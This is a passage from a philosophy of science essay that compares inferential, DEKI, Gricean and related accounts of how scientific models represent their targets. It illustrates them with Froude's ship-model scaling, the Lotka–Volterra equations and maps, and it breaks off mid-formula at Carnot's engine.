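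In 2004 Suárez recommended deflationism about representation "from the start", mainly on the grounds that similarity and isomorphism fail as accounts of it. Contessa objects that the failure of two accounts hardly shows that no substantive account can succeed. Contessa also finds Suárez's position ambiguous, because he sometimes denies that representation has any deeper features and sometimes says that it has different ones in different cases. The 2015 comparison with Ramsey, Wright and Horwich resolves much of this ambiguity, but it does less to answer Contessa's objection, since showing that an account is deflationary in a clear sense does not show that its rivals must fail. Nguyen (2025), in *Mauricio Suárez, Inference and Representation*, makes a similar complaint about the book. Nguyen agrees that models are too varied to share one concrete relation to their targets, but thinks Suárez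 is too quick to conclude that his own view is the only alternative.

### Why this inference and not another?

Contessa thinks that Suárez leaves people's ability to reason from model to target as a brute fact, which would make surrogate reasoning "as mysterious and unfathomable as soothsaying or divination". But Suárez does have an answer in each particular case. The engineer calculated a force of five tons using a scale and a rule about rectangles, neither of which is mysterious. Suárez declines to give a general answer that covers engineers, astronomers and people playing with pens.

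Nguyen develops the objection in his review by asking why a practice licenses one inference and not another. The practice lets people infer from the pens that ships can crash, but not that ships are full of ink. If Suárez says that there is nothing to explain here, Contessa's mystery remains. If he points to the means used in each case, those means might share a form that philosophers could study, even if no single relation is present every time. He could also point to social norms, as Robert Brandom does in explaining how language works, but in the book he denies any commitment to the core of Brandom's view. Nguyen adds that the comparison with truth does not solve this problem, because deflationists about truth can still have a theory of what words refer to.

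This objection seems largely right to me. The person who set up the example let the pens' positions stand for the ships' positions and gave the ink no role, so we do not infer that the ships are full of ink. Similarly, an engineer's scale lets lengths on paper stand for lengths of steel. These cases appear to share something that Suárez's two conditions leave out. He could reply that "standing for" is just a name for whatever rules of inference people have adopted. But he would still have to explain how people come to adopt one rule instead of another.

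Nguyen and Frigg, in their 2022 book, also ask what makes a model represent its target. In Hudson's summary, they think Suárez gets the order wrong, because people usually have some idea of what a model means before they ask what to infer from it. Someone looking at Watson's model, for instance, has to know that its pieces stand for parts of a molecule before concluding anything about bonding angles. But on Suárez's account anything can have force towards anything, so force contributes little to a model's meaning and the inferences have to supply the rest. Brewer and Carrera (2024), in *Mauricio Suárez, Inference and Representation*, quote Nguyen and Frigg's verdict that accepting such an account "seems to amount to abandoning the philosophical project" of understanding how representation works.

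Suárez could admit that he has abandoned that project and say that we should study how scientists actually use models instead. This reply is fair if such studies can provide the missing explanation. Brewer and Carrera are sympathetic to this approach but think the book does too little of it. It attributes models' force to social conventions, but mostly uses its examples to confirm the account after the fact and does not show how the conventions came about. The Forth drawings partly support this criticism. Their history explains why engineers wanted a bridge that could withstand strong winds, but reveals much less about how engineers came to share the rules for reading such drawings.

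Hudson, Nguyen, and Brewer and Carrera all regret that the book does not engage more with earlier criticism. Suárez may have more to say. The Institute Vienna Circle's announcement of a lecture, *Inference and Representation Reconsidered* (2025), mentions a few ways his views have developed since he finished the book.

### Hudson on the model and its success

Hudson raises two further problems, both about the Forth Bridge. One is that it is unclear which object is the model. Hudson has two copies of the book, with the same drawings, but does not therefore have two models of the bridge. The cover shows people in place of the bridge's parts, and Hudson takes this to be the same model too. So the model seems to be something other than any of these sheets of paper, and Suárez does not say what. Hudson compares the question to a police officer's question about who was driving a car. A description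 of what drivers typically do would not answer it, because the officer wants to identify a particular person.

Suárez could reply that the copies count as one model because the same rules apply to all of them and lead to the same conclusions. The picture with people may help someone see which parts of a cantilever are pulled and which are pushed, but nobody could use it to calculate the wind on a panel, so by the standard of inferential capacity it seems to be a different model of the same target, not another copy. This gives Suárez a way to count models, though it does not settle what kind of thing a model is. His account may not need to settle that, since he lets anything that supports the reasoning serve as a model.

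Hudson's other problem is how to explain success. If someone asks why the bridge has not fallen down, Hudson says, we point to the model. But the drawings can't keep the bridge up, because it would still stand if we destroyed them all, and the engineers' successful inferences can't keep it up either. Hudson concludes that the model must be something more than drawings and inferences.

The objection seems to treat two explanations as one. The bridge stays up because of the shape and strength of its steel. The drawings help explain how the builders came to assemble the steel that way, and the drawings could do so even if someone had burned them afterwards. We don't need a further object, the model itself, to explain either fact.

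Hudson has a better case in the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of linked equations for the numbers of predators and prey. Suárez says that the numbers in the Adriatic Sea could satisfy these equations by a correlation that is "entirely spurious or arbitrary", with nothing to explain it. Hudson concludes that a good model has to correspond to something in the world, and thinks that admitting this means giving up inferentialism. But Suárez can accept that facts about the animals explain why the model's predictions come true, and still deny that these facts make the equations a model of the animals. If the correlation turned out to be spurious, the equations would still represent the Adriatic populations, but badly. The example does show that inferential capacity alone can't explain why a model succeeds.

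### Where Suárez and Giere agree and where they part

Giere and Suárez agree that nothing represents anything until people use it to do so, and that similarity does not make something a representation. Neither gives necessary and sufficient conditions for representation, and Suárez regards Giere's 2004 paper as implicitly deflationary. Both describe representing as something people do. In a passage that Contessa quotes, Giere doubts whether this activity is best "thought of as a relationship at all", and Suárez says it is a mistake to identify representation with any relation between model and target.

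Giere and Suárez disagree about how models represent. Giere relies mainly on similarity. Suárez refuses to favour any one means, but requires that the model support inferences, a condition missing from Giere's formula. The difference matters little for the teacher's spring, where Giere would say that the teacher claims a similarity between two periods, and Suárez that the teacher infers one period from the other. It matters more for an equation about a quantum particle. Giere has to find a respect in which an abstract object resembles the particle, while Suárez only has to show that physicists can use the equation to reason about the particle.

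Giere and Suárez also give users different roles. Giere holds that the scientist does the representing and includes the purpose in his formula, whereas Suárez holds that the model represents. Purposes matter indirectly in Suárez's account, through the uses that give the model its force and the skills people need to reason with it. A model can therefore still represent its target, on his account, when the person holding it does not know how to use it.

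Finally, Giere's W has to be an aspect of the real world. Suárez puts no such condition on the target, so he can say, without adjusting his account, that Baker's drawings represented the Forth Bridge before anyone had built it, and that models of the ether represented the ether.

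## What licenses an inference from model to target

Suárez declines to explain in general why pens that stand for ships license the conclusion that the ships could crash, but not that they are full of ink. Other philosophers agree with him that models represent only because people use them. But they think a general explanation is possible, though they disagree about what it is.

### Denotation, demonstration and interpretation

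R. I. G. Hughes's 1997 account divides work with a model into three activities. The model *denotes* its target. The user carries out a *demonstration*, which establishes a result about the model, and then *interprets* this result as a claim about the target.

In the spring example, the physics teacher lets an abstract oscillator denote the spring in the classroom. The teacher demonstrates that the oscillator has a period of 0.628 seconds, and interprets this to mean that the real weight will take about that long to bounce. Anyone can check the demonstration without looking at a spring, so the licence to draw a conclusion about the real weight must come from the interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Hughes for saying little about what interpreting a result involves. Hughes offered his account only as a "modest suggestion" about what to look for in theoretical models,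 not as a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The account describes what the teacher does, but does not explain why the oscillator's period carries over to the real spring when the model spring's lack of mass does not.

### Pairing the parts of model and target

Contessa (2007) makes interpretation more precise by defining an *analytic interpretation*. The user picks out the relevant objects in the model and in the target, along with some of their properties and relations. The user then takes the model to denote the target, and each chosen object in the model to denote exactly one chosen object in the target, with none left over. Each chosen property or relation in the model also denotes one of the same kind in the target, so a relation between two objects must denote a relation between two objects. Adopting an analytic interpretation is enough to make the model represent the target,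 although Contessa allows that other kinds of interpretation may be possible.

An interpretation gives the user rules of inference. If each pen denotes a ship, and touching denotes colliding, a user who sees the pens touch may infer that the ships collide. The user has not paired the ink with anything, so nothing about the ships follows from it. This answers Nguyen's question about the ink better than Suárez's two conditions do. The pairing resembles an isomorphism, but the user only has to take the parts to correspond. The ships may not behave as the pens do, so the conclusion may be false.

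Some kinds of error are harder for Contessa to accommodate. Nguyen and Frigg describe a map on which green denotes forest. If farmers have cleared one of the woods since the map was printed, the map licenses a false conclusion about that place. But if they have cleared all of them, green is supposed to denote a property that nothing in the target has, and it is unclear how the user can pair the two. Elay Shech raised this objection in 2015. A model that includes an object missing from the target raises the same problem. The encyclopedia notes that the objection relies on a very strict reading of Contessa.

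José Díez avoids the problem by appealing to what users intend. On his 2020 account, the user thinks of both the model and the target as collections of objects with properties and relations, and intends the relevant parts of the model to stand for parts of the target. Every relevant part of the target must have something that stands for it. Díez sets separate conditions for success. The intended parts of the target must exist and behave as their counterparts in the model do, and the model must serve the user's purposes because they do. A user can intend green on the old map to stand for forest even where no forest is left, so the map still represents the area, but unsuccessfully.

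Nguyen and Frigg think both accounts still tie the model too closely to its target. Physicists use the Ising model to study sudden changes such as a metal becoming magnetic. The model contains infinitely many sites, but a metal bar contains only finitely many atoms, so nobody can pair them one to one. A defender of Contessa or Díez could leave the sites out and pair only large-scale features, such as the magnetisation of the model and of the bar. But the model's transition is perfectly sharp only because the number of sites is infinite, so it is hard to treat the sites as irrelevant.

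### How a shipbuilder gets from two newtons to 31,250

The shipbuilder's towing tank shows how far reasoning with a model can be from simply carrying its properties over to the target. Nguyen and Frigg explain the method, which the engineer William Froude developed in the nineteenth century. A moving hull meets friction from the water and also has to push water aside, which makes waves. Froude dragged planks through a tank in Torquay, with finishes that included varnish, tin foil and bare wood, and arrived at a formula for the friction:

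R_F = f S V^1.825

Here S is the area of the hull under water, V is the hull's speed, and f is a number that depends on the hull's length and roughness. The builder needs the model to find the resistance from waves.

Suppose the ship is 100 metres long, has 2,000 square metres of hull under water, and must sail at 7.5 metres per second, or about 15 knots. The builder's 1:25 model is 4 metres long and has 3.2 square metres of hull under water. Froude found that a ship and a model of the same shape make the same wave pattern when the ratio of their speeds is the square root of the ratio of their lengths. The square root of 25 is 5, so the builder tows the model at 1.5 metres per second. At the ship's speed, the model would make a different wave pattern.

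The tank's instruments record a total resistance of 13.4 newtons. If f is 1.7 for the model, friction accounts for

1.7 × 3.2 × 1.5^1.825 ≈ 11.4 newtons,

which leaves 2 newtons for the waves. At matching speeds, wave resistance is proportional to the amount of water that the hull displaces. The ship is 25 times as long, as wide and as deep as the model, so it displaces 25³ = 15,625 times as much water, assuming that the water in the tank and the sea has the same density. The ship's wave resistance is therefore

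2 × 15,625 = 31,250 newtons.

The builder calculates the ship's friction directly from the formula. If f is 1.4 for the longer hull, the friction is about 110,700 newtons. The total resistance is then about 142,000 newtons, and overcoming it at 7.5 metres per second takes a little over a million watts.

A builder who multiplied the model's wave resistance by the scale would get 50 newtons, which is 625 times too small. Multiplying the model's total resistance of 13.4 newtons by 15,625 would give about 209,000 newtons, which is almost 50% too high, because friction scales differently from wave resistance.

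The builder never claims that the ship has the same resistance as the model, or even 25 times as much. A defender of similarity could correctly answer that the two hulls have the same shape and the same ratio of wave resistance to displaced water, and Froude's rule would not work if the shapes were different. But a builder would not know to compare that ratio without Froude's results. Nguyen and Frigg say that in such a case people attach the label "resemblance" only after working out the reasoning in some other way.

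### The DEKI account

Nguyen and Frigg build their own account around rules like Froude's. They call it DEKI, after denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. They define a model as an object together with an interpretation, which pairs features of the object with features of some subject matter. The subject matter need not include any actual target. For example, the economists Phillips and Newlyn built a machine of pipes and tanks in which the flow of water stood for the flow of money, and each litre stood for a certain sum.

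The account has four conditions:

1. The model denotes the target.
2. The model *exemplifies* certain features, which means that it has them and also refers to them. A card in a paint shop exemplifies its colour but not its rectangular shape, although in a geometry class it might exemplify the shape. The ship model exemplifies its resistance in the towing tank, but not in a travel agent's window, where nobody could measure it. For a machine like Phillips and Newlyn's, it is enough to have the features under the interpretation.
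3. The model comes with a *key*, which converts the exemplified features into features that the target might have. In the towing tank, the key for wave resistance multiplies by 15,625.
4. The user *imputes* at least one of the converted features to the target, by claiming that the target has it.

The user's claim can be false, so the account allows for misrepresentation. It also covers models of ships that nobody builds. Such a model is a "ship-representation", because people interpret it in terms of ships, but it does not represent any particular ship. Nguyen and Frigg require denotation, so they would have to describe ether models the same way, while Suárez would not have to.

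A key may rest on theory, as in the towing tank, or on convention. Chemists read acidity from the colour of litmus paper, though red does not resemble acid. The scale on an engineer's drawing of the Forth Bridge is also a key, as are many of the rules that Suárez calls horizontal.

Nguyen and Frigg use a different kind of key for the stunt planner's jump. Let r be the amount of air resistance, which the model leaves out. If making r small enough brings the car's path as close as we like to the model's path, a planner who knows that r is small may conclude that the real path will be close to the calculated one. Nguyen and Frigg call this a *limit key*. It would fail if the behaviour changed abruptly at zero. For example, a function that equals 2 when r is zero and 1 for every other value of r never approaches 2 as r shrinks. They report that one can prove mathematically that air resistance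 causes no such abrupt change. But the planner has also treated the car as a sphere and the road as perfectly flat. Nobody is going to produce a proof for every such simplification, so in practice planners have to rely on what they already know about how objects move.

DEKI requires a key but does not supply one. Nguyen and Frigg call the key a blank that model users have to fill in, and think no general theory could fill it in for them. This seems right, since a philosopher could not have worked out the exponent 1.825 without experiments on planks dragged through water. But DEKI still leaves open what makes one key better than another.

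### Starting from justified inferences

Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, reverse the order of explanation. On their view, *thoroughgoing inferentialism*, a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They therefore have to explain what justifies such a conclusion without assuming that the model already represents anything. They do this with five conditions, which they call *entitlements*, and illustrate them with the Lotka–Volterra equations:

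dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

As pure mathematics, these equations describe only how two quantities change. In general, x and y rise and fall in cycles that peak at different times, but both stay constant if x = γ/δ and y = α/β.

*Characterisation* requires a scientifically plausible reading of the symbols. Lotka and Volterra took x and y to be the numbers of prey and predators. They read α as the growth rate of the prey and γ as the rate at which predators die or leave, while β and δ describe how predation affects each population. Ecologists objected that αx lets the prey multiply without limit when there are no predators. Whether this matters depends on *relevance*, which requires the model to be able to answer scientists' questions under that interpretation. A simplification is harmless if it does not distort the answers.

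*Measurement* requires sound methods for finding any values the model needs. Ecologists applied the equations to lynx and the hares they ate in nineteenth-century Canada by using the Hudson's Bay Company's pelt records, which show a ten-year cycle. *Derivation* requires the result to follow from the model. *No defeaters* requires that no fact refute the conclusion or undermine the model's support for it.

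Suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.02, γ is 0.5 and δ is 0.005. The steady populations are then 100 units of prey and 30 of predators. Fishing that removes a tenth of each population per year lowers α to 0.5 and raises γ to 0.6, which changes the steady populations to 120 and 25. Fishing both species therefore favours the prey. Volterra used this kind of result to explain why predatory fish became relatively more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. The derivation is simple algebra, but biologists can apply it to the Adriatic only if they have a plausible reading of the symbols and there is no better explanation of the change. If a disease had killed many of the prey in those years, for instance, that could be a defeater.

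As long as the fishing rate is below the prey's growth rate, the steady number of prey rises and the steady number of predators falls. This holds whatever the exact values are, so the conclusion doesn't require measuring them. Khalifa and colleagues say that measurement matters when the answer depends on such values, but they also call all five entitlements necessary. The most sensible reading is that a model automatically meets the measurement condition when nothing needs to be measured.

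They also explain why scientists talk about representation at all, using an account modelled on Brandom's account of truth. Someone who replies "That's true" to a remark endorses it without adding a further claim. Similarly, an ecologist who says that the equations represent the lynx and hares endorses a set of inferences about these animals and authorises others to draw them. On this view, representation is not a relation that makes the inferences legitimate. Saying that a model represents poorly means that few of its relevant conclusions hold up. For example, the simple equations fitted some of the Canadian data so badly that the hares appeared to be eating the lynx.

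### Whether denotation comes back in

Critics of inferentialism suspect that it relies on a hidden relation between model and target, such as similarity, isomorphism or denotation. Khalifa and colleagues call this the *smuggling objection*. They think it succeeds against an earlier attempt by Xavier de Donato Rodríguez and Jesús Zamora Bonilla to apply Brandom's ideas to models. In *Models, representation, and idealization*, Zamora Bonilla defends the view that models are "inferential prostheses" and argues that this view does not depend on ontological assumptions about denotation.

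In answer to the objection, Khalifa and colleagues accept that scientists use words that refer to hares. Appealing to words is not circular, because most people in the debate agree that models represent in a different way from words. Reading x as "the hare population" connects a symbol to a phrase, but does not by itself make x denote any hares in Canada. Khalifa and colleagues then treat "x denotes the hares" as they treat "represents". Anyone who says it endorses certain inferences from facts about x to facts about the hares.

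In *Smugglers of reference*, Sartori (2026) argues that this does not work. The prey in the model differ from real hares in that their number varies continuously, they are all alike, and they die only when a predator eats them. Under characterisation, we think of x as a population of such idealised prey, but someone still has to connect them to the animals in Canada. Until someone does, we cannot say whether a result is relevant, what to measure or what would count as a defeater. Even calling the prey "idealised" presupposes a target that they simplify.

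Sartori also denies that people who take a model to represent something thereby endorse its conclusions. Cosmologists published the steady-state model of the universe in 1948 and worked on it for almost twenty years. The model ruled out the background radiation that astronomers detected in 1964. The cosmologists used it to produce testable hypotheses, which they did not need to regard as justified beforehand. Khalifa and colleagues could reply that a model needs only some justified conclusions, and that the steady-state model correctly described the universe as expanding. Their account would then fit this example, but it would still imply that a model whose relevant conclusions all failed does not represent its target at all. This conflicts with the usual view that even a very bad model can misrepresent something.

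Sartori also objects that the entitlements admit too many targets. We can draw justified conclusions from a hammer about the hand that holds it, the nails it strikes and the factory that made it, but the hammer does not represent any of them. The entitlements would also make the Lotka–Volterra equations represent Volterra, because we can learn something about him from them. The natural reply is that nobody has characterised the parts of the hammer as parts of a hand. This seems good, but it makes characterisation pick out the target, which is a role Sartori assigns to denotation.

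The remaining disagreement is smaller than it appears. Sartori's notion of denotation is minimal, since people can establish it by deciding what a model stands for, even without saying so. Sartori also accepts that a model may come to denote its target because earlier inferences from it succeeded. Khalifa and colleagues say that scientists describe the target while they build the model, and that this makes the conclusions about that target rather than another. Both sides therefore need somebody to pick out a target. The case of the engineer who misread the capacitor suggests that Sartori is right to treat this as a separate step, because the equation was about that circuit before anyone had tested a prediction.

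### Whether DEKI lets in too much

Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, two of the three inferentialists, have also criticised DEKI. They say that an analysis of representation has to block unjustified inferences, and that DEKI cannot "distinguish justified surrogative inferences from unjustified ones" (quoted in Frigg and Nguyen 2022, *DEKI and the Mislocation of Justification*).

DEKI's four conditions do not seem to distinguish a builder who applies Froude's rule to the towing tank results from a careless one who uses the scale as the key for wave resistance. Suppose the careless builder concludes that the ship will meet 50 newtons. The model still denotes the ship and exemplifies its own wave resistance, and the builder has a rule for converting one number into another and imputes the result to the ship.

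Frigg and Nguyen reject the criticism, and a distinction that Sartori credits to them helps explain why. An inference is *derivationally correct* if the user has read the model properly, including its key, and *factually correct* if the target has the feature the user imputes to it. The reasons to believe the target has that feature come from outside the model, for instance from tests on the target or from other models. The stunt planner who measured the angle wrongly made a derivationally correct inference, but the car still went into the river. An account of representation that blocked this inference would have trouble explaining how the model misrepresented the jump.

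This answer works well for the stunt planner but is less complete for the careless builder, whose mistake is in the key itself. Nguyen and Frigg call a builder who simply scales up the resistance "misinformed", and say that understanding a key requires knowing the practices and background knowledge of the people who use it. So the right key for the ship model seems to be the one that naval engineers have established, whatever an individual builder believes, in which case the careless builder has misread the model. But the difference between good and bad keys then depends on the engineers' practice, and DEKI does not explain what makes a practice reliable. The five entitlements provide more of an explanation, since they require engineers to justify their measurements and check for defeaters.

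### The barrel and the scale model

The accounts also differ over why the shipbuilder learns more from a scale model than from an empty barrel. On Hughes's account, the builder can let the barrel denote the ship, tow it through the tank, and interpret the result. The account requires nothing of the barrel except that the builder can demonstrate something with it.

Contessa and Díez require the barrel to have parts that the builder can match with parts of the ship. The builder can easily do this, for example by letting the front of the barrel stand for the bow. The barrel then licenses conclusions about the ship, most of them false. Díez can say that the barrel fails his conditions for success because it does not behave as the ship does, but neither account gives the builder a way to find this out in advance.

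The DEKI account requires the barrel to have a measurable resistance, which it does, and requires a key for converting that resistance into the ship's. Froude's rule applies only to hulls of the same shape, so a builder who multiplied the barrel's wave resistance by a ratio of displacements would have no reason to trust the answer. The builder decides which ship the barrel denotes and which of the barrel's features matter, but no decision can make Froude's rule hold for a barrel.

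Khalifa and colleagues set the strictest condition for the barrel to represent the ship. On their account, the barrel's shape is a defeater for any conclusion about the ship's wave resistance, and if that is the builder's only question, the barrel does not represent the ship at all. Nguyen and Frigg's verdict, that the barrel represents the ship inaccurately, seems more natural. But Khalifa and colleagues' entitlements better explain why the builder should have made a scale model instead.

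## How much the users of a model can decide

Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen think that people can make one thing represent another simply by stipulating that it does. In their best-known example, someone at dinner stipulates that the salt shaker represents Madagascar. A guest who knows this can then ask what your favourite land mass is, and you can answer by pointing at the salt. Callender and Cohen hold that scientific models represent in the same way, and that similarity, isomorphism and inference matter only to which representations are useful. A shipbuilder can stipulate that an empty barrel represents an ocean liner, but that won't make the barrel predict the liner's resistance.

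### The case for stipulation

Scientists can represent the same gas with a model, a sentence or a diagram. It would be surprising if each of these had its own way of being about the gas. Callender and Cohen therefore explain most kinds of representation in terms of a more basic kind, which they usually take to be mental representation. They call this approach *General Griceanism*, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who explained what speakers mean in terms of what they intend their hearers to believe.

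The story of Paul Revere, which they take from Longfellow's poem, shows how the explanation works. Revere and a friend agree that the friend will hang one lantern in a Boston church tower if the British are coming by land, and two if they are coming by sea. Two lanterns represent a sea crossing, though they look nothing like one, because the two men have agreed on a code and the friend intends Revere to form a belief on seeing them. If the British come by sea and the friend hangs only one lantern, Revere will believe something false, but the lantern will still represent the British as coming by land, because the code gives one lantern that meaning.

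This explanation still leaves the large problem of explaining how thoughts come to be about things. Callender and Cohen accept this, but point out that everyone needs a theory of thought anyway, and that such a theory would make other kinds of representation easy to explain.

Even if stipulation is enough, Callender and Cohen argue, people have reason to build scale models because some representations are much more useful than others. An upturned right hand has roughly the shape of the state of Michigan, so people can use it to show where a town lies. A left hand could represent Michigan too, but it would usually be a foolish choice. Scientists avoid Weierstrass's function, a curve that is continuous but has no slope anywhere, because they usually want to differentiate the functions they use, and they avoid live jellyfish because jellyfish sting. These are practical reasons against using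 something as a model, and they do not show that a jellyfish, for example, could not represent an economy.

On this view, Giere's similarity and Suárez's capacity for inference do not compete, because each is one reason for choosing a particular model. Callender and Cohen call such reasons "pragmatic", but they allow that these reasons can concern knowledge. Scientists want to learn about the world, so they usually choose models that help them do so.

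### Whether stipulation is enough

Adam Toon's reply is the mildest, since it rejects the simplest version of General Griceanism but keeps the general idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Toon pointed out in 2010 that representation could depend on people's thoughts without depending on a bare stipulation. He illustrates the difference with a block that people could let stand for methane and still use only as a counter. He proposes that scientists use models as props in a kind of make-believe.

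Chuang Liu's 2015 objection, which Ruyant discusses in *True Griceanism* (2021), goes further. Liu distinguishes symbols from *epistemic representations*, which people use to learn about something. An airline's logo brings the airline to mind without giving any information about its routes, whereas a map gives people new beliefs. A logo can work by convention alone, but a mapmaker also has to arrange the map's symbols so that people can learn from them. Liu thinks this makes a map a different kind of representation from a logo, not merely a more useful one.

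A salt shaker that stands for Madagascar seems to be the same kind of case as the logo, but the encyclopedia suggests a way to learn something from the shaker. If it is to the right of the pepper mill, diners might infer that Madagascar is east of Mozambique. To do so, they must also let the mill stand for Mozambique and right stand for east.

Callender and Cohen could answer that the diners have simply made more stipulations. They would be right, so Liu has not shown that the shaker alone fails to represent Madagascar. But the extra stipulations give the diners a rule for drawing conclusions, which naming the shaker did not. The encyclopedia reasonably asks for an account of how such reasoning works, even if we treat this as a question about usefulness. Contessa's interpretations, the keys of the DEKI account and the entitlements of thoroughgoing inferentialism are all attempts to give one,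 so Callender and Cohen seem to have reclassified the question more than they have eliminated it.

Boesch's *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017) argues that a scientist cannot make a model represent something just by stipulating that it does. Announcing that the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey now represent genetic drift (random change in how common genes are) would not make them represent it. By contrast, if the smell of honeysuckle reminds someone of golf, nobody else can say that this person is wrong. Boesch thinks that scientists have to *license* a model as a representation of its target, through the way they build it, receive it and use it.

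Vito Volterra and Alfred Lotka arrived at their equations by different routes, which Knuuttila and Loettgers compare in *Modelling as Indirect Representation?*. Volterra wanted to reproduce the rises and falls in fishery statistics. He began with one species, described in words how its numbers change, translated the description into an equation, and then added other species. Lotka started with a very general equation for how matter moves among the parts of a system, and applied it to chemical reactions as well as to predators and prey. For Boesch, this work is part of what makes the equations represent animals. If the two men had instead drawn a five-pointed star and stipulated that it represented predators and prey, the star would not have been even a bad scientific representation.

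Callender and Cohen would say that the star represents predators and prey but is useless. This part of the dispute is largely about words, since the star could serve as a label on a chart. But careful construction can't be what gives a model its target. An ecologist who carelessly writes a minus sign for a plus, so that the prey die out even when nothing eats them, has still written a model of the prey, though a bad one. The history Boesch describes is better at explaining why the equations are worth using and why one scientist can't change what everyone else takes them to represent.

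Ruyant adds that licensing is not unique to models. A dove represents peace no matter what any one person stipulates, and we can learn why from the symbol's history. Boesch accepts that something similar happens in art, but expects licensing in science to differ because scientists have different aims.

### The maker, the user and the community

Boesch's argument raises the question of whose intentions count, since the maker's intentions do not always settle what a model represents. Volterra developed his equations for fish in the Adriatic, and ecologists now use them for predators and prey in general. Boesch also gives the example of Flannery O'Connor, who told a student that the significance of a character's hat was to cover his head. Boesch thinks the hat might still represent something if it fitted the rest of the story and readers came to understand it that way.

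Relying on the present user's intentions can also lead to the wrong conclusion about what a model represents. Ruyant imagines someone who uses a map of Mexico City to find their way around New York. If this person's intention settled what the map represents, it would be a map of New York. But it would also be odd to say that New York has nothing to do with what they are doing, since they are using the map to form beliefs about the streets there.

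Ruyant's solution uses a part of Grice's theory that Callender and Cohen left out. Grice distinguished what a speaker means on one occasion from what an expression means in a language. A speaker may say "moth" and mean a butterfly, but the word still means moth. Ruyant (2024), in *Two senses of representation in science*, defines two corresponding senses of "represent":

- A person uses an object to represent a particular thing if they follow rules for working with the object and interpreting the results, form beliefs about the thing in this way, and accept that doing so is a reliable way to gain knowledge.
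- A kind of structure represents a kind of thing in a community if the community considers it appropriate to use instances of the structure in this way.

The map therefore represents New York for this traveller, but in general it represents Mexico City. It would still be a map of Mexico City if nobody used it.

The second definition is about kinds because communities rarely approve particular uses one by one. Physicists accept the equation for a simple pendulum as a model of pendulums, although none has considered whether it suits Ruyant's grandmother's clock. In it, *l* stands for the length of whichever pendulum someone is studying, much as "I" stands for whoever is speaking. The same explanation fits the engineer who misread the label on a capacitor. Physicists accept equations of that form for springs and circuits, and the engineer's own use made this one about a particular circuit.

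Distinguishing what a model represents in a particular use from what it represents in general seems better than choosing between the maker, the user and the community. We need to know what the traveller used the map for to explain why they took a particular turning in New York, while a librarian deciding where to shelve it needs to know what it represents in general. The maker may also decide what a map represents in some cases, such as when somebody sketches one to show a visitor the way to their house.

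The first sense also covers new models, which have no history of use. If only communal acceptance counted, Volterra's equations could not have represented any fish until other people adopted them.

#### Incompetent users and users who disagree

Under Ruyant's first definition, even incompetent users can represent things. In one of Ruyant's examples, a superstitious person looks for lottery results in coffee grounds, using rules invented on the spot. This person counts as using the grounds to represent the results, which sounds absurd only if we expect a representation to be a good one.

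The traveller with the wrong map follows the usual rules for reading maps but applies them to the wrong city, whereas a student who makes a mistake in solving the equation for the right pendulum breaks the rules of algebra. The student's mistake changes neither what the equation represents in general nor which pendulum the student is studying. Suárez also appeals to rules of correct use when he refers to competent users, and Ruyant understands this competence as the ability to follow the community's norms.

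Users can also use a model differently without disagreeing. Suárez's spiral staircase, for example, can stand for a spring when one student uses it and for DNA when another does. But if the students argue about what a diagram in their textbook represents, one of them may be wrong, and they can find out by learning how biologists use such diagrams. Boesch treats disagreements among specialists about how to use a model as part of scientific practice. That seems right, but these disagreements may not always have an answer. If half the specialists in a field take a model to describe real populations and half take it to describe imaginary ones, there may be no fact yet about what it represents in general, although each group's use is clear.

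### What users cannot decide

Ruyant leaves open why a community accepts a model, and the reasons may include habit or the fame of the model's author. In Ruyant's view, the norm for using the model makes it a representation, and its reliability can at most explain why people adopted that norm. Someone might worry that this makes science a matter of opinion.

The staircase shows why this does not follow. Suppose its handrail is 1 metre from the central axis and climbs 3 metres in each turn. Some students use the handrail to represent one strand of a DNA molecule, and decide that the ratio of climb to radius matters but the steel does not. The handrail's ratio is 3. A strand of DNA is about 1 nanometre from its axis and climbs about 3.4 nanometres in each turn, so its ratio is about 3.4. The staircase's ratio is therefore about 12 per cent too low.

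Whether that is close enough depends on the purpose, as with the physics teacher's spring. It might do for a poster but not for calculating the length of a piece of DNA. The students chose the target, the respect in which the staircase should match it, and how much error to tolerate, but they did not choose the 12 per cent. If they had picked a spring with a ratio of exactly 3 as the target, the staircase would have fitted perfectly, but they would have learned nothing about DNA.

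A student who tolerates more error is less likely to be wrong, but also claims less. With a tolerance of 15 per cent, students can infer from the staircase that the strand climbs between about 2.6 and 3.5 nanometres per turn. With a tolerance of 90 per cent, they can infer only that it climbs between about 1.6 and 30 nanometres per turn, a range too wide to be of much use.

Once users have chosen a purpose, they are not free to choose any tolerance they like. The stunt planner who mismeasured the drawbridge calculated a speed 37 per cent too low. Even if the planner declared an error of 40 per cent acceptable, the car would still end up in the river. If the planner wants the car to reach the other side, the bridge and the laws of motion determine how much error is too much.

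Callender and Cohen consider a similar worry about realism, the view that our best theories describe things that really exist. People can stipulate that a model represents electrons just as easily as they can stipulate that one represents phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning objects released. Callender and Cohen reply that the model of electrons is better by the realist's own standards, such as success in prediction and explanation. They are less definite about how anyone can represent something that does not exist. They suggest that the chemists may only have believed they were representing something, or that people may build the idea of phlogiston out of ideas of real things.

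The users' choice of which features to model doesn't change which features exist, but it can still affect what they find out. If a community leaves a feature out of its models for long enough, its members may stop looking for it, even though none of their claims about other features is false.

### Models as tools for learning

If users settle what a model represents, but whether it fits depends on the world, then knowing that something is a representation doesn't tell us how anyone learns from it. Tarja Knuuttila sees this as a reason to look beyond representation. *Modelling and representing* (Knuuttila 2011) treats models as *epistemic tools*, things people make in order to learn by building and manipulating them. On this view, philosophers should study what modellers do with particular materials, diagrams or equations, as well as how a finished model relates to its target.

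The choice of materials or symbols affects what people can learn. Volterra described the same fish in words and in equations, but he wrote that mathematical analysis led "much farther than the language and ordinary reasoning" could, because he could derive laws from the equations that he could not have found by thinking about the verbal description.

Knuuttila and Mieke Boon develop this view with the ideal heat engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824. Carnot imagined an engine that wastes nothing through friction or leaking heat. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

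1 − T_cold/T_hot,

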